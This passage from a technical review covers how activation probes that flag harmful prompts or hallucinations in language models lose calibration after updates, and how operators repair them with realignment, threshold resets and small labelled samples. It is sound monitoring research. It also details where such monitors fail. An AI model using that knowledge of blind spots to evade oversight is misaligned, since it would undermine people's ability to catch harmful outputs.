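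Resetting the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of 1,000 stored harmless prompts on the new model brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine cases of the first group. The reset did not always restore the old detection rate. After Mistral-7B's first instruction tuning, the probe with the reset threshold flagged 63% of the harmful prompts in one set, down from 71% before the update, and 35% in the other, down from 40%. In the remaining seven cases, detection stayed close to its old level or rose.

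The effect of an update also depends on what the model is trained on. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B on general instructions and, separately, on safety preferences. On a logarithmic scale, the safety version's false-positive rate was 5.5 to 5.8 times as far from its target as the general version's. Both versions' average activations moved nearly at right angles to the probe's weights, but the cosine was about 0.04 for the safety version and at most 0.003 in magnitude for the general one. Safety training may push harmless prompts towards the side that the probe treats as harmful. An update that teaches a model to decline questions it cannot answer might similarly disturb a hallucination probe.

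### Fine-tuning, quantisation and realignment

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) found that updates often damage a probe's ranking itself. The experiment covered two models, four kinds of safety probe, twelve updates, six layers and five random seeds, which gave 2,520 usable combinations. Some updates quantised the model, storing its numbers with fewer bits to save memory. Others used LoRA fine-tuning, which trains small added matrices while the original weights stay fixed, or QLoRA, which does the same on a quantised model.

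| Update | Combinations | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, three kinds | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

Quantisation, unlike fine-tuning, is meant to preserve the model's behaviour, and it seems to leave the activations nearly unchanged too. The type of probe also made a large difference. Of the combinations with a probe for personal information, 57% lost at least 0.05, compared with 8% of those with a probe that separates unsafe requests from similar safe ones. In a small test of 12 combinations, probes on the model's responses lost 0.08, and probes on the prompts lost 0.03. Post-answer hallucination probes may therefore be more fragile than pre-answer ones.

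Shire and Kim's own LoRA updates lowered AUROC by a median of only 0.009. Shire and Kim could not explain why this result differed from Duan's. The choice of layer may explain part of the difference, because their main results use the layer where each probe worked best on the old model, while Duan pooled six fixed layers.

Duan trained new probes on the updated activations, and these recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. The information was still in the network, but the old probe's weights no longer matched the direction that encoded it. Duan's realignment method corrects this without labels. The operator runs the same texts through the old and new models, then fits a matrix $A$ that maps each new activation to an approximation of the old one. The old probe scores $A h_{\text{new}}$.

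Duan tried realignment on 216 combinations. In 105, the probe had not lost enough AUROC to need a repair. Realignment repaired all of the other 111, under a lenient criterion that required recovering only half of the lost AUROC or bringing it above 0.70. Recovery was often almost complete. For example, the probes for personal information had lost 0.13 to 0.15 and returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) saw the same pattern in a model that was still training. Probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps, and a linear map plus a constant restored them in all nine cases. A rotation alone recovered about half of the loss.

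Shire and Kim applied realignment to their own probes and measured the false-positive rate at the old threshold. They fitted one map by ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients) and another that was orthogonal, which allows only rotations and reflections. Realignment preserved the ranking in every test, but the false-positive rate was off its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests with ridge regression and in 13 of the 27 with the orthogonal map.

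These findings do not contradict each other, because Duan judged repairs by AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold. If a map narrows the spread of the scores around their mean by a tenth, the answers keep the same order, but the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold falls from 1% to 0.5%. Shire and Kim also did not repeat Duan's test exactly. Duan does not state how to fit the map, and Shire and Kim's probes had lost almost no AUROC for realignment to restore. On the evidence of these two papers, realignment is a good way to recover a lost ranking, but an operator has to reset the threshold afterwards.

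### Repairs that use unlabelled traffic

To reset the threshold, the operator needs prompts known to be harmless. Ordinary traffic is easier to get, but its scores depend on both the update and the base rate, so an operator who uses only those scores can mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other.

Quantile transfer flags a constant share of traffic. If the old threshold flagged the highest-scoring 1.4% of traffic on the old model, the new threshold flags the highest-scoring 1.4% on the new model. This worked well in Shire and Kim's tests when 1% of prompts were harmful both before and after the update. The false-positive rate was 0.98 to 1.09 times its target. When the harmful share rose to 5%, the additional harmful prompts took up most of the fixed number of alarms. The threshold went up, the false-positive rate fell to between 0.12 and 0.31 times its target, and the probe caught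 only 21% to 32% of harmful prompts. At a harmful share of 25%, it caught 4% to 7%.

A hallucination monitor would have the reverse problem after an update that made errors rarer. If the error rate fell from 0.50 to 0.25 and the distribution of scores within each class stayed the same, quantile transfer would still flag half of the answers. For the monitor with normally distributed scores, this would raise the false-positive rate from 0.20 to 0.36.

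Restandardisation adjusts the probe's inputs. Before training, developers usually standardise each number in the activations by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. After an update, they can recompute those averages and standard deviations on the new model and keep everything else the same. Shire and Kim did this with the probe's original training prompts, half of them harmful, and got false-positive rates of 1.01 to 1.71 times the target. When they instead used traffic that was 1% harmful, the rates were 5 to 10 times the target on one set of prompts and 22 to 24 times on the other. Restandardising with this traffic was worse than doing nothing in eight of nine cases.

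This happens because the average of a balanced training set lies midway between harmful and harmless prompts, while the average of ordinary traffic lies close to the harmless ones. Subtracting the traffic average moves harmless prompts to where the midpoint used to be, nearer the threshold. Subtracting the average would also hide a change in the error rate. For the monitor with normally distributed scores, the average log-odds is 0 at a base rate of 0.50 and −0.71 at 0.25. An operator who blamed the update for this drop would add 0.71 to every score. The error rate estimated from the corrected count would then be 0.46, almost hiding the fall from 0.50 to 0.25.

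Unlabelled scores cannot always distinguish the two causes. *Rankings survive, scales drift*, an anonymous submission to the ICLR 2027 machine-learning conference cited by Shire and Kim, shows that any correction based only on such scores will give miscalibrated probabilities after some updates. In the running example, an alarm rate of 35% could mean an error rate of 0.25 at the old operating point or 0.50 at a changed one. The probability that an alarm marks a real error is 0.57 in the first case and 0.86 in the second. Because the unlabelled scores are identical, any correction based on them gives the same probability in both cases and is wrong in at least one.

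The result still allows some repairs without labels. If an operator knows that the base rate is unchanged and that the update moved all scores equally, subtracting the shift from the new scores is correct, but the operator can't confirm either condition from the scores.

*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) describes the same difficulty after a change of data. Its probe decides whether a video question-answering model has seen enough to answer. On a new benchmark, the probe's accuracy was 14% at the old threshold and 87% at a threshold chosen for the new data. The paper argues that a label-shift estimator could not have fixed this, because it starts from the alarm rate at the old threshold, which no longer works. Temperature scaling could not have helped either, since it doesn't change the decisions at a threshold of 0.5.

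### Why hallucination labels expire

Whether a prompt is harmful does not depend on the model, so Shire and Kim could run old prompts through a new model and keep the prompts' labels. A hallucination label, however, applies only to a particular model's answer. Qwen3-14B wrongly answered "York", but a later version may answer "Glasgow", and the stored label would not apply to that new answer.

Labels collected before an update can become wrong even if the model's error rate stays the same. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) recommends counting the questions that a model got right before post-training and wrong afterwards separately from those that changed the other way, because the two can cancel out in an average. Suppose a model answers 500 of 1,000 questions correctly, and an update makes it get 100 of those wrong and 100 others right. The error rate is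 still 0.50, but 200 of the 1,000 old labels are now wrong.

These labels would spoil the repair that worked for harmful prompts. Suppose the update left the monitor's true-positive rate at 80% and its false-positive rate at 20%. The developer runs the 500 questions that the old model answered correctly through the new model and counts every alarm as a false positive. The monitor flags 80 of the 100 new errors and 80 of the 400 answers that are still correct, so its false-positive rate appears to be 32%. For the monitor with normally distributed scores, the developer would raise the threshold until the apparent rate returned to 20%. This would reduce the true-positive rate to 64% and the real false-positive rate to 9%, even though the real false-positive rate was already 20% before the adjustment.

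With a post-answer probe, the developer can also run the old questions and answers through the new model and set the threshold on the resulting activations. The old answers are fixed texts, so York is still the wrong answer whichever model processes it. But this only measures how the probe handles the old model's answers, and the new model may write longer answers or make different mistakes. According to Shire and Kim, the anonymous study of post-training updates found that resetting a threshold restored the false-positive rate only when the inputs came from the population used to validate it.

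Pre-answer probes need new labels after an update, because their labels record whether the model will answer correctly, and that depends on the new model's answers. Realignment, which maps the new model's activations to the old model's, has a related weakness. If the map reproduced the old activations perfectly, the probe would give every question its old score and so predict the old model's errors. The old score would still be right for a question about harmful content, but it would be a false alarm for a question the new model has learned to answer.

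After an update, a developer can reuse the same questions and reference answers to collect and grade new answers. Hu and colleagues did this to compare models before and after fine-tuning, using GPT-5-mini as the judge and training new probes for each version. After fine-tuning, AUROC rose for detectors that compare sampled answers, apparently because the answers varied less in length, while the results for the probes were mixed. Even a monitor that never reads activations may therefore need recalibration after an update.

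### Truth and hallucination probes on other models

*CHORD* (2026) trained three kinds of hallucination detector on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-3-8B, and applied each one directly to the other two models. All three kinds worked well on the model they were trained on but did little better than random guessing on the others, even though the activations had the same number of dimensions. Successive versions of one model should be more alike than these three unrelated models, so the result is a poor guide to the effect of an ordinary update.

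Several studies compare truth directions in more closely related models. Du (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found that the direction separating true from false statements was very similar before and after post-training, and that the earlier model's direction could be used to steer the later model. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that the kinds of falsehood such a direction covers changed. Probes transferred better between ordinary factual errors and sycophancy (false answers given to please the user) in base models than in chat models.

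Truth probes often use statements whose correct labels are the same for any model. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026), for example, includes a pair of statements that differ only in whether a man named Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army or the Marine Corps. A probe can keep classifying such statements correctly after an update and still misjudge the new model's own answers. Wu and Wei treat a new probe with new labels as necessary for each new model, even for fixed statements.

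Bakker and Louizos (2026) came closer to testing a probe on a model's own answers in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*. They describe each text by the angles between its activations and those of several hundred fixed anchor texts. These angles are often comparable between models even though the raw activations are not, so a probe trained on one model's angles can score another's without new labels. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the probe picked out the correct option with an AUROC of 0.96 both on its own model and on others. On TruthfulQA, its AUROC fell from 0.89 on its own model to 0.73 on others.

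Those labels are also fixed, since the correct option is the same for every model. But Bakker and Louizos also trained probes to predict, from the first 128 tokens of a model's solution to a mathematics problem, whether the solution would be correct. Across their three types of task, the transferred probes kept on average at least 85% of the AUROC above chance that probes had on their own model. They judged these transfers by ranking and by the share of positives caught at a false-positive rate of 10%, not by whether an old threshold or probability remained correct.

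*Rankings survive, scales drift* examined calibration on a model's own errors, using probes that predict when the model's answers to questions about images are wrong. Shire and Kim report that post-training mostly shifted the probes' scores. The ranking was preserved, as it was for the probes that flag harmful prompts, but the probabilities did not stay calibrated.

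## Checking a correction and recalibrating with a few labelled outputs

An operator who has corrected a monitor without labels can also check the correction without them. These checks can reveal that the correction is wrong, but confirming that it is right requires someone to label answers from the new setting. A few hundred labelled answers are often enough.

### Does any base rate fit the scores?

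If label shift holds, the target's score histogram is a mixture of the two source histograms, one for wrong answers and one for correct ones. *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift* (Vaz, Izbicki and Stern, 2018) uses this fact to test whether label shift holds. The test finds the mixture closest to the target scores and measures the remaining gap, such as the largest difference between the two cumulative distributions. It then simulates many samples of the same size under label shift. The p-value is the share of simulations with a gap at least as large as the real one. The tests that Saerens and colleagues and Lipton and colleagues proposed instead assume label shift and check whether the base rate has changed.

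The test applies to the weaker form of label shift described earlier, in which the monitor's outputs within each class keep their old distribution even if the inputs change. Vaz and colleagues write $g$ for the output, which can be a score or a verdict, and their ratio estimator compares three averages of it:

$$\hat\pi = \frac{\bar g_{\text{target}}-\bar g_{\text{correct}}}{\bar g_{\text{wrong}}-\bar g_{\text{correct}}}$$

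The last two averages come from labelled source answers, and the estimator clips its result to between 0 and 1. If $g$ is 1 for an alarm and 0 otherwise, the estimator is the corrected count. If $g$ is the score, it is the version of BBSE that uses average scores. The estimate is most precise when the two class averages are far apart compared with the spread within each class. In tests on five datasets with 300 labelled items each, scores gave smaller errors than verdicts in nearly every case.

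### Do different estimates agree?

An operator can also compute the corrected count at several thresholds and compare the results with each other and with EM. They should agree apart from sampling error. In the earlier example where every score's odds were double the correct value, the corrected count gave 0.25 and EM gave 0.61. The operator should ideally run this comparison on held-out source answers first. A disagreement there probably means the scores are badly calibrated, while one that appears only in the target suggests that the scores within a class have changed.

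Both checks can miss large errors. Suppose, as before, that a new setting adds 0.5 to every log-odds from the monitor with normally distributed scores, and that the true base rate is 0.25. The corrected count estimates the base rate at 0.45, 0.40 and 0.37 with thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and EM estimates it at about 0.40. These estimates roughly agree, but all are at least 12 percentage points too high. The histogram gives only weak evidence of the error. Any mixture of the source histograms has 44.5% of scores between 0.2 and 0.8, and the target has 48.1%. With 1,000 target outputs and 1,000 source labels, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

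With a monitor that gives only two scores, the checks are almost empty, because any alarm rate between 20% and 80% passes both.

A pre-answer probe passes both checks perfectly after the temperature changes, even in the earlier example where the estimated error rate was 0.50 and the true rate was 0.65.

Vaz and colleagues describe another change that the test can miss. If correct answers in the target score exactly as wrong answers did in the source, the target histogram matches the source histogram for wrong answers, and the estimated error rate is 100%, although the true rate in their simulations was 60%. The test usually detected a change in one class's scores, but it lost its power when the two classes' scores became similar.

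### Calibrating each setting separately

Because the operator chooses the temperature and model version, there is no need to infer their effects from scores. The operator can run a set of questions with reference answers at every combination of temperature and version in use, mark the model's answers, and set a separate constant term and threshold for each.

In the pre-answer example, labelled answers would show the true error rates at the higher temperature, 0.86 among alarms and 0.44 among the rest.

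The simplest repair is an intercept-only update, which adds the same number $b$ to the log-odds of every score. Maximum likelihood chooses the $b$ that makes the average new score equal the share of marked answers that are wrong. Under label shift, $b$ would be an estimate of $\log r$, the correction for a new base rate. Here $b$ is 0.94, which moves the two scores from 0.80 and 0.20 to 0.91 and 0.39. The new scores are closer to the true shares but still too far apart. Platt scaling, which also fits a slope, would get both right with a slope of 0.74 and a constant of 0.79.

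A slope takes more labels to estimate. With 50 labelled answers, its 95% margin of error is about 0.50, so a developer couldn't tell 0.74 from an unchanged slope of 1. With 200, the margin is about 0.25. Error in the constant could put all the odds off by a factor of two with 50 answers, 1.4 with 200 and 1.2 with 1,000. Sampling ten answers to each question doesn't provide ten times as much information, because answers to the same question are not independent.

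The remaining risk is that the reference questions differ from live traffic. Questions with short, checkable answers may be easier than what users ask, and a new model version may have seen a public question set in training. If the error rate is 0.25 on the reference questions but 0.10 in live use, the example monitor's precision will be 0.31, not the expected 0.57. The operator can compare the monitor's scores on the two sets of questions at the same setting. A clear difference is a warning, but similar scores don't prove that the error rates are similar, which the operator can confirm only by labelling some live answers.

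### What eight labelled videos repaired

*Have I Seen Enough?*, an October 2026 study of video question-answering models, measured how far a few labels can repair a probe on new data. Its labels record whether the video shown so far contains the evidence for an answer, not whether the model's answer is wrong. The probe can therefore judge correctly whether the evidence has appeared even when the model hallucinates, but the problem with the threshold is the same.

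The researchers trained a linear probe on 3,059 video windows, of which 68.8% contained the evidence and so counted as ready. They applied it unchanged to 3,913 windows from another benchmark, OVO-Bench, where only 13.1% were ready. Its AUROC there was 0.748, compared with 0.832 for a probe trained on the new data. But at the old threshold it classified 99.3% of the windows as ready, which is why its accuracy was so low.

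They then refitted only the threshold on eight randomly chosen videos, tested it on the others, and repeated this 200 times. An intercept-only update gave an accuracy of 0.865. Choosing the threshold with the highest TPR − FPR gave only 0.696, because that criterion weights both classes equally even when one is rare. OVO-Bench has an average of 93 labelled windows per video, so each refit used roughly 750 labels, though from only eight independent sources.

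The table gives accuracy on four sets of new data:

| New data | Share ready | Old threshold | Intercept refitted on eight videos | Best threshold | Always "not ready" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OVO-Bench | 13.1% | 13.8% | 86.5% | 86.8% | 86.9% |
| Fine-grained Action | 27.3% | 57.6% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 72.7% |
| NExT-GQA | 19.7% | 67.4% | 80.1% | 80.6% | 80.3% |
| ActivityNet | 18.5% | 47.2% | 81.0% | 81.5% | 81.5% |

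In seven of the full experiment's twelve combinations, the base rate had shifted. The old threshold's accuracy there was on average 23 points below the best possible, and refitting it on eight labelled videos closed 92.7% of that gap. In the other five, half the windows were ready, as in the balanced data, and the old threshold was already within 0.8 points of the best. Refitting on eight videos made accuracy slightly worse in those cases, because the new threshold was noisier than the old one. An operator who doesn't know the new base rate can't tell in advance which case applies.

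The last column of the table shows that the repaired probe was little more accurate than a rule that always predicts the majority class. Even with the best threshold, it beat that rule by at most 2.8 points in the seven shifted combinations, and on OVO-Bench it did slightly worse. The labels mainly stopped the probe from classifying every item as ready. But accuracy gives both kinds of error equal weight, so the probe's ranking could still be useful for choosing which items to review, or where a miss does much more harm than a false alarm.

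The paper's objection to label-shift estimation is that it relies on verdicts from the broken threshold, 99.3% of which were positive here. That doesn't rule out an estimator that uses another threshold or the full scores. A stronger objection is that the scores within each class had almost certainly changed, so EM would have failed too. When ready windows become rarer, label shift should lower the average score of any probe that ranks better than chance. The probe's average score on the new data was instead 0.94, well above what one would expect even from the source data. The mixture test would probably have exposed the problem, but it couldn't have supplied a new threshold.

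### How many labels an operator needs

The simplest way to use labels is to check a random sample of target outputs and count the errors. The next table gives 95% intervals for the base rate when the observed error rate equals the true one. The last column gives the range of precision for the example monitor implied by the interval at a base rate of 0.25, if its TPR and FPR haven't changed.

| Labels | True rate 0.05 | True rate 0.25 | True rate 0.50 | Precision at 0.25 |
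|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 to 0.15 | 0.15 to 0.38 | 0.37 to 0.63 | 0.42 to 0.71 |
| 200 | 0.03 to 0.09 | 0.20 to 0.31 | 0.43 to 0.57 | 0.49 to 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 to 0.07 | 0.22 to 0.28 | 0.47 to 0.53 | 0.54 to 0.61 |

Fifty labelled outputs are enough to detect a fall in the error rate from 0.50 to 0.25. Two hundred give a narrower interval for the error rate than the example monitor's corrected count from 1,000 unlabelled outputs, without assuming label shift.

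A limit on false alarms has its own minimum. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* gives the number of correct outputs needed to certify a false-positive rate of at most $\alpha$ with confidence $1-\delta$:

$$m \ge \frac{\log\delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

If exactly 5% of correct outputs score above some value, the chance that $m$ independent correct outputs all score at or below it is $0.95^m$, which first drops below 5% at $m = 59$. A developer who sets the threshold at the highest score among 59 correct outputs can therefore be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is at most 5%. A 10% limit takes 29 correct outputs and a 1% limit takes 299. Wrong answers don't count towards these numbers, so the developer has to label about 79 answers to find 59 correct ones at a base rate of 0.25, and about 236 at a base rate of 0.75.

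With the minimum number of labels, the threshold is usually stricter than it needs to be. For the monitor with normally distributed scores, a threshold at exactly 5% false positives catches 52% of errors, but setting it at the highest score from 59 correct outputs typically catches only about 33%. With 372 correct outputs, the developer can set the threshold at the twelfth-highest score, which typically catches about 44%.

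The paper's experiments show two ways certification can fail. For an agent that operates business software in a web browser, the researchers had only 23 independent negative cases, too few to certify even a 10% limit on false alarms, so the method set no threshold despite an AUROC of 0.874. In a test of whether agents would follow instructions planted in their data, a threshold certified for 10% false alarms raised them in 14 of 75 cases, or 18.7%. The certificate covers sampling error but not a change in the data between calibration and testing. If both sets of cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been under 0.2%.

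In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) also certify a minimum true-positive rate (TPR). Their probe predicts failures of robots controlled by models that turn images and instructions into movements. A minimum TPR, a maximum false-positive rate (FPR) and a minimum base rate together give a lower bound on precision. If a developer certifies a TPR of at least 0.70 and an FPR of at most 0.25, and labels show a base rate of at least 0.20, at least 41% of alarms will be real.

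Podolinsky and colleagues ran this procedure on 14 splits of simulated tasks. It set no threshold in four to seven of them, depending on the target, because the probe could not meet the requested rates. On tasks seen in calibration, both guarantees held in every certified run. On new tasks, the false-positive limit held in 40% to 86% of certified runs. A common alternative that controls only false positives always returned a threshold, but it met its limit in at most 21% of runs on new tasks. Certification made the thresholds safer, but new tasks still required new labels.

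### Combining labels with monitor scores

Counting errors in a labelled sample ignores the monitor, which has also scored thousands of unlabelled outputs. Prediction-powered inference uses both. Earlier it gave the wrong answer because the labels came from the source. When the labels are a random sample from the target, it is unbiased however poor the monitor is. The tuned version that Chen and colleagues tested starts from the share of errors in the labelled sample and adjusts it:

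$$\hat\pi = \bar y_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\,(a_{\text{unlabelled}}-a_{\text{labelled}})$$

Here $a$ is the alarm rate. If the labelled sample happens to have a lower alarm rate than the rest of the traffic, it probably has a lower error rate too, so the formula raises the estimate. The best $\lambda$ depends on how strongly alarms and errors are correlated. With $\lambda = 1$, as in the original form of the method, using the example monitor at a base rate of 0.25 would give a slightly less precise estimate than using the labels alone.

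The table shows how many plain labels each label is worth when the unlabelled sample is very large. In the last column, half the labelled answers have alarms and half don't.

| TPR / FPR | Random labels, base rate 0.05 | Random labels, 0.25 | Random labels, 0.50 | Half on alarms, any base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 / 0.05 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 0.80 / 0.20 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.60 / 0.40 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

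For the example monitor at a base rate of 0.25, 200 labels combined with the monitor's outputs give about the same precision as 284 labels alone, a factor of 1.4. Using the full range of scores from the monitor with normally distributed scores raises this factor to about 1.7. A weak monitor adds almost no precision, but with a well-chosen $\lambda$ it does little harm.

Vaz and colleagues instead take a weighted average of the ratio estimate and the share of errors in the target labels, giving more weight to whichever has the smaller expected squared error. In the running example with 50 target labels, the ratio estimate gets 76% of the weight, and the margin of error falls from about 12 points to 6.

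That margin is valid only under label shift. In the earlier case, where the operating point changed and the corrected count gave 0.35 when the true rate was 0.25, the weighted average would be about 0.33. Comparing the two estimates before averaging them is a sensible precaution, but it would detect this discrepancy only about one time in three with 50 labels and about six times in ten with 200. Prediction-powered inference is safer when the operator doubts that label shift holds.

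### Choosing which outputs to label

Random sampling wastes labels when errors are rare, because most of them go to unflagged answers that are nearly all correct. An operator can instead choose outputs by score, provided that the estimate allows for the choice. Chen and colleagues give a formula for this as an extension of their method. Let $m_k$ be the predicted probability that output $k$ is wrong, $e_k$ the chance that the operator selects it for labelling, and $y_k$ its label (1 if wrong). $R_k$ is 1 for selected outputs and 0 for the rest:

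$$\hat\pi = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k\left[m_k+\frac{R_k}{e_k}\,(y_k-m_k)\right]$$

Dividing by $e_k$ gives more weight to the kinds of output that the operator rarely selects. The estimate is then right on average even if the predictions $m_k$ are poor, as long as the operator didn't fit them to the same labels and every output has some chance of selection.

Labels are most informative where the outcome is least certain, so the best plan selects each output with probability proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is its chance of error. For the example monitor, this plan assigns half the labels to alarms and half to the rest, whatever the base rate. At a base rate of 0.05, each label chosen this way is as informative as 1.6 random ones, instead of 1.1. The interval is still rough at that rate, because 100 unflagged answers would contain only about one error.

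Forgetting the weights biases the result. At a base rate of 0.25, a sample split evenly in this way would contain 32% errors. Operators who send only alarms to reviewers face a more serious problem. They can estimate the monitor's precision from those labels alone, but not the base rate, because the labels don't cover the errors the monitor misses.

### Watching for a change over time

Error rates can also drift without any known change of setting. An operator who recomputes an ordinary 95% interval every day will eventually see a false alarm, because each check is another chance for one. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses bounds that remain valid however often the operator checks.

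At each step, the method takes one labelled output and 15 unlabelled ones. A second model marks all 16, and the method uses the one true label to correct for that model's bias. It keeps a lower bound on the average error rate since monitoring began, and raises an alarm when that bound exceeds an upper bound on the source error rate plus a tolerance. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a limit the operator chooses, whatever the second model's accuracy.

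Zhang and colleagues tested this on Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model answering questions from several benchmarks. From step 200 they gave it harder questions, and the true average error rate rose above the permitted level at about step 280. Their method raised an alarm at about step 500, and a method that used only the labels did so at step 530. A more accurate second model led to earlier alarms. With GPT-4.1 as the marker and an automatically tuned $\lambda$, the average alarm came at step 450.

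Saving 30 to 80 labels is useful, but the alarm still came at least 170 steps after the limit was passed. These experiments allowed a total false-alarm probability of 25%, and allowing a lower probability would lengthen the delay. Part of the delay comes from averaging over the whole period, since the 200 good steps at the start dilute the later errors. An operator who knows when the temperature or the model changed can restart the average at that point.

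The method works for any loss between 0 and 1, so an operator can also track the squared difference between the monitor's score and the label. That would reveal worsening calibration even if the model's error rate stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues used this kind of squared loss to monitor an image classifier.

### A procedure for each kind of change

After a change of temperature:

1. Count outputs that reach the length limit separately, so that runaway text doesn't inflate the error rate.
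2. Rerun the reference questions at the new temperature and mark the answers. Don't estimate the error rate from the scores of a pre-answer probe.
3. Refit the constant term, and fit a slope as well if there are at least 200 marked answers. A threshold based on costs can stay where it is on the corrected probabilities. Reset a threshold that has to meet a target for precision or false alarms.
4. Mark about 50 live outputs at random. If their error rate differs from that of the reference questions by more than about 12 points, mark more and calibrate on the live outputs instead.

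After a change of task:

1. Run the mixture test and compare the corrected counts at several thresholds with EM. If they clearly disagree, discard the unlabelled estimate. If they agree, treat it as provisional.
2. Mark 200 outputs from the new task, half with alarms and half without, and weight them when estimating the base rate.
3. Compare the share wrong in each half with what the old and the corrected scores predict. If the example monitor flags 35% of answers, covariate shift predicts 80% wrong among alarms and 20% among the rest, while label shift predicts 57% and 8%. Keep the old scores in the first case and apply the odds correction in the second. If neither fits, refit the constant and the slope to the labels.
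4. If the AUROC on the marked outputs is close to 0.5, train a new probe.

After a change of model version:

1. Set aside the old hallucination labels, rerun the reference questions on the new version and mark its answers.
2. Measure the AUROC of the old probe on these answers. If it has fallen, realign the activations or train a new probe.
3. Reset the threshold even if the AUROC hasn't changed. A certified limit of 5% false positives takes at least 59 newly marked correct answers, and several hundred will allow a less strict threshold.
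4. Refit the constant term, check it against marked live outputs, and restart sequential monitoring from the day of the release.
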